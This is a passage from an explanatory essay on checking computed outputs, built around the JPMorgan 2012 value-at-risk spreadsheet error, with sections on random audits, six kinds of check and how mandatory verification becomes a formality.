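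Random audits fill this gap. A computer picks some unflagged outputs at random, and someone checks them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If 100 audits find one fault, the 892 unflagged outputs probably contain about nine. The sample has to be fairly large. Even if the auditors recognised every fault they saw, 100 audits would have about a 30% chance of missing all ten faults, while 300 audits would have less than a 2% chance.

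Auditors will overlook some faults, so their count is likely to be too low. An office can estimate how many they miss by planting known errors in copies of old outputs, much as researchers did with radiologists. If the auditors find 12 of 20 planted errors, d is about 0.6. The office can also include sound outputs to estimate f, which is how often auditors spoil one. The test is limited because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

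### JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office held them in a portfolio run from London. To limit its risk, the bank used value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. At the 95% level, losses should exceed the VaR on about one day in 20.

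Two inquiries examined the model that produced this figure. JPMorgan Chase's management task force published its report in January 2013, and the bank cautioned in the filing that announced it (*Form 8-K*, 2013) that regulators might see the facts differently. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) drew on the task force's report, internal emails and interviews.

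The office adopted a new VaR model at the end of January 2012. It ran on a series of spreadsheets into which its developer, Patrick Hagan, entered data by hand, often for hours a day. One step should have measured the relative change in a rate by dividing the change by the average of the old and new values:

intended change = (new − old) ÷ [(new + old) ÷ 2].

*The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the task force's finding that the spreadsheet took the difference between the old and new rates and "divided by their sum" instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet's formula gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change.

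The step applied to hazard rates, which measure how likely borrowers are to default, and to estimates of how correlated defaults are. Halving the changes also halves their volatility, the typical size of the movements the model used to estimate possible losses. Campbell (2016) writes in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* that the bank significantly understated its trading risk as a result.

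When the new model took effect, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The formula error may not explain the whole fall, even though VaR fell by exactly half, because the new model also differed from the old one in other ways. The task force said only that the error "likely" lowered VaR. The gap between the two models also varied. The Senate subcommittee writes that the new figure stayed 30% to 50% below the old model's, though its own figures for April 6 ($68 million and $192 million) imply a gap of 65%. Neither inquiry isolated how much of the fall came from the formula.

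### Why the bank accepted the lower figure

The office needed a lower VaR because on January 16 the figure passed the office's $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. The office's risk managers told senior colleagues that a new model would soon lower the figure by 44%, and didn't order the traders to cut their positions. On January 23 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million. Dimon later said he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk team. Also on January 23, the head of the office's credit trading told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" who were reviewing the model.

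The traders, the office's risk staff and Hagan also sincerely expected a lower number. They all thought the old model exaggerated the risk, so the fall looked like a correction. JPMorgan told the subcommittee that it hadn't changed the model to let traders take more risk. The subcommittee rejected this, partly because of an email from December 2011. The email described a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changes to models. The evidence suggests that the traders wanted a lower figure before anyone had checked it, but it doesn't show that anyone put the faulty formula there on purpose.

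Contrary evidence was easy to find. Hagan had called his method conservative and said that the problems he described generally led to a higher VaR. He later told the subcommittee that he had never fully understood the old model and didn't know exactly why his gave lower results. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but this time its reviewers didn't compare the two models' results.

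Kwak argues that the error escaped inspection because it understated volatility. If the spreadsheet had doubled the volatility instead, the office couldn't have placed such large bets, and its quantitative analysts would have inspected the model. He reasons from incentives and doesn't count errors in each direction, but his argument fits the emails. It also applies outside banking, where a sales manager who hopes for growth has a reason to question a low forecast and accept a high one unchecked.

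This was only partly automation bias. Staff accepted a computed figure despite contrary evidence, but many accepted it because it suited them, and they had just rejected another computer's figure because it was unwelcome. This also happened to a separate estimate of how much the portfolio could lose over a year in badly stressed markets. The estimate rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion in late February, and one of the office's risk managers called it "garbage". The eventual loss was close to $6.3 billion, though that alone doesn't prove the estimate was accurate, since it described a rare worst case.

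Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the portfolio tripled in size, from $51 billion to $157 billion by the net face value of its contracts. The Senate subcommittee believes the portfolio could not have grown that much without the new model. It also blames the bank for leaving the office's limit at $95 million despite a recommendation to lower it to $70 million to suit the new figures. A storm forecaster faces the same problem when a new model calculates CAPE differently and her old danger threshold no longer fits.

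The decision rule would have favoured a check by a wide margin. Suppose a check takes an analyst a day, costs $2,000, has a 50% chance of revealing a fault if there is one, and carries no risk of spoiling a sound model. If finding the fault avoids a $100 million loss, the check pays if the chance of a fault is above 0.004%, or one in 25,000. The bank as a whole would have gained from the check, but the traders could have lost their room to trade.

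### Six checks on the same error

| Check | What it would have shown | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute one case by hand | 9.5% by hand, 4.8% in the spreadsheet | Yes |
| Test units and limits | A percentage, and a VaR below its limit | No |
| Change one input | A 1% rise in a rate recorded as 0.5% | Yes, in that cell |
| Compare old and new models | $132 million and $66 million | It would have raised the alarm |
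| Estimate independently | A VaR well above $66 million | Probably |
| Trace an odd value to its source | The faulty formula | Yes, if someone found $66 million odd |

The person checking should recompute one case by hand, working from the written description of the method. If she copies the formula from the spreadsheet, she will repeat the mistake and get 4.8% again.

A hand calculation covers only the case she chose and the data she was given. Kwak notes another flaw in the model, which gave some rarely traded contracts the same price from one day to the next. A hand calculation would show no change in such a price, just as the spreadsheet did, although the contract's real value may have moved. It also wouldn't reveal that some of the model's inputs were out of date, as Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* reports.

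**Testing units and limits** takes the least effort of any check, and a computer can do it for every output. A unit test would catch a bot that confuses millions with billions, but not the bank's error, because dividing by a sum and dividing by an average both give a percentage. The bank's limit didn't help either, because it was only an upper limit and the error lowered VaR. A lower limit would have helped, such as an alert whenever VaR falls by more than 20% in a day while the positions stay the same size.

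Testing values one by one can also miss errors that add up. During the first quarter of 2012 the traders valued their contracts at favourable prices, most of which fell between buyers' and sellers' quotes. Each price could pass the test, but together they reduced the reported losses by $512 million compared with prices midway between the quotes.

**Changing one input** can expose a faulty formula if the checker looks at the intermediate result. If a rate rises from 100 to 101, the recorded change should be about 1%, but the spreadsheet would have shown 0.5%. Someone who watched only the final VaR might have missed the error, because the VaR would still have moved in the right direction. Doubling every position would not have exposed the error either, because the VaR would have doubled, as it should.

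This check is particularly good at finding data that a calculation leaves out. Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013) describes a spreadsheet that the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used to study countries' debt and growth. According to three other economists, its calculation left out the first five countries, including Australia and Canada. That and other disputed choices changed average growth in heavily indebted countries from 2.2% to −0.1%. Although recomputing the figure for any included country would have found nothing wrong, typing an absurd growth rate for Australia would have exposed the omission, because the average wouldn't have moved.

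To find out why a new model's VaR differs from the old model's, an analyst could replace one part of the old model at a time. In an invented example, new price data lower the VaR from $132 million to $126 million, the new formula for changes lowers it to $63 million, and the remaining parts raise it to $66 million. The formula causes nearly all of the fall, and checking it with a hand calculation would reveal the mistake in minutes.

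Models can also share a fault. Jascourt and Bua found that the main US regional weather model mixed moisture through too shallow a layer of air, which distorts CAPE. A second model, which used a different mixing method, had the same type of problem, and its finer-grained version was worse than its coarser one. A forecaster who compared the models would have been falsely reassured. Jascourt and Bua suggest estimating the depth of the layer from the temperature profile instead and recalculating CAPE.

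An analyst could have made an independent estimate before opening the spreadsheet by choosing a few large positions, looking up how far their prices had moved on bad days, and working out a rough loss. Comparing a rough estimate like this with the spreadsheet's result can reveal an error of 50%, though not one of 5%.

The analyst would have done better to base her estimate on market prices from outside the office than on the traders' reported results. An estimate from those results might have looked reassuring, because the traders' losses averaged only a little over $8 million a day in the last nine trading days of January. Later in the quarter, their favourable prices also made reported losses too small. The analyst's first estimate can mislead her too. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record an estimate before they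 see an AI's, but warn that a mistaken first estimate can become an anchor. They haven't tested their procedure on practising accountants.

Comparing the VaR with later losses is another independent test, but it takes time. If daily results follow a bell curve and the VaR is half of what it should be, losses will exceed it on about eight of 40 trading days instead of two. The traders had already built up the position by April 10, when the portfolio lost $415 million after news reports about the trades. That loss was about six times the new model's VaR a few days earlier and about twice the old model's.

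**An analyst can trace an odd value to its source.** Starting from $66 million, she could have worked backwards through each calculation to the changes in rates and the wrong denominator. Tracing finds causes that the other checks only suggest. But someone must first notice that the value looks odd, and people rarely do when it is the value they hoped for. Two errors that cancel each other can also leave a total that looks normal.

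Finding the source of a number is only the first step in checking it. When Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the origins of 18 figures, a simple text search ranked the right page first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. Someone still had to read the table and make sure that the figure was for the right year and in the right unit.

Checks on a new model should start by comparing its output with the old model's, because the bank already had both numbers and a difference of half would have justified the remaining checks. For daily outputs, automatic upper and lower limits can screen every value, and people can recompute a few random cases by hand.

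### When a required check becomes a formality

JPMorgan required its Model Review Group to approve every VaR model. The group noticed that this one relied on error-prone manual work and asked for plans to fix the problems, but nobody set completion dates, and the office never finished the work. In one email, staff agreed to start using the model before the review was complete if the January tests looked all right. The national bank regulator received copies of emails about the change but asked no questions at the time.

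A separate group was responsible for checking the traders' prices. When the bank's controller reviewed those prices in the spring of 2012, she found the $512 million difference but accepted the prices as consistent with industry practice. Companies must also evaluate every quarter whether their controls over public disclosures work, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. JPMorgan declared its controls effective in the same quarterly report that disclosed a trading loss of about $2 billion.

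Huang and colleagues warn that mandatory verification can become "ceremonial" and use up scarce time. One cause is that staff who must check every output, when nearly all are sound, learn that signing the form without looking almost never has consequences. Sales planners who approve later forecasts with little scrutiny as a meeting drags on may be doing the same. Another cause is that the form records only that a check took place, so staff can sign it without opening the spreadsheet.

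An office can reduce this problem by requiring fewer checks and choosing them with the decision rule and random audits. It can occasionally plant a known error in a test copy to see whether the checks still catch errors. It can also assign the checking to someone who gains nothing from the result. Hagan ran his own model and reported to the people whose trades it measured. Project Finance International reports that someone in another part of the bank spotted an error in the office's VaR calculation.

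The form should require an answer that a person can't give without doing the check. For the VaR model, it could have required one rate on two dates, the change calculated by hand, and the change in the spreadsheet. Anyone who filled it in would have had to write 9.5% next to 4.8%. The bank would also have needed a rule against using the model until someone had explained the difference.
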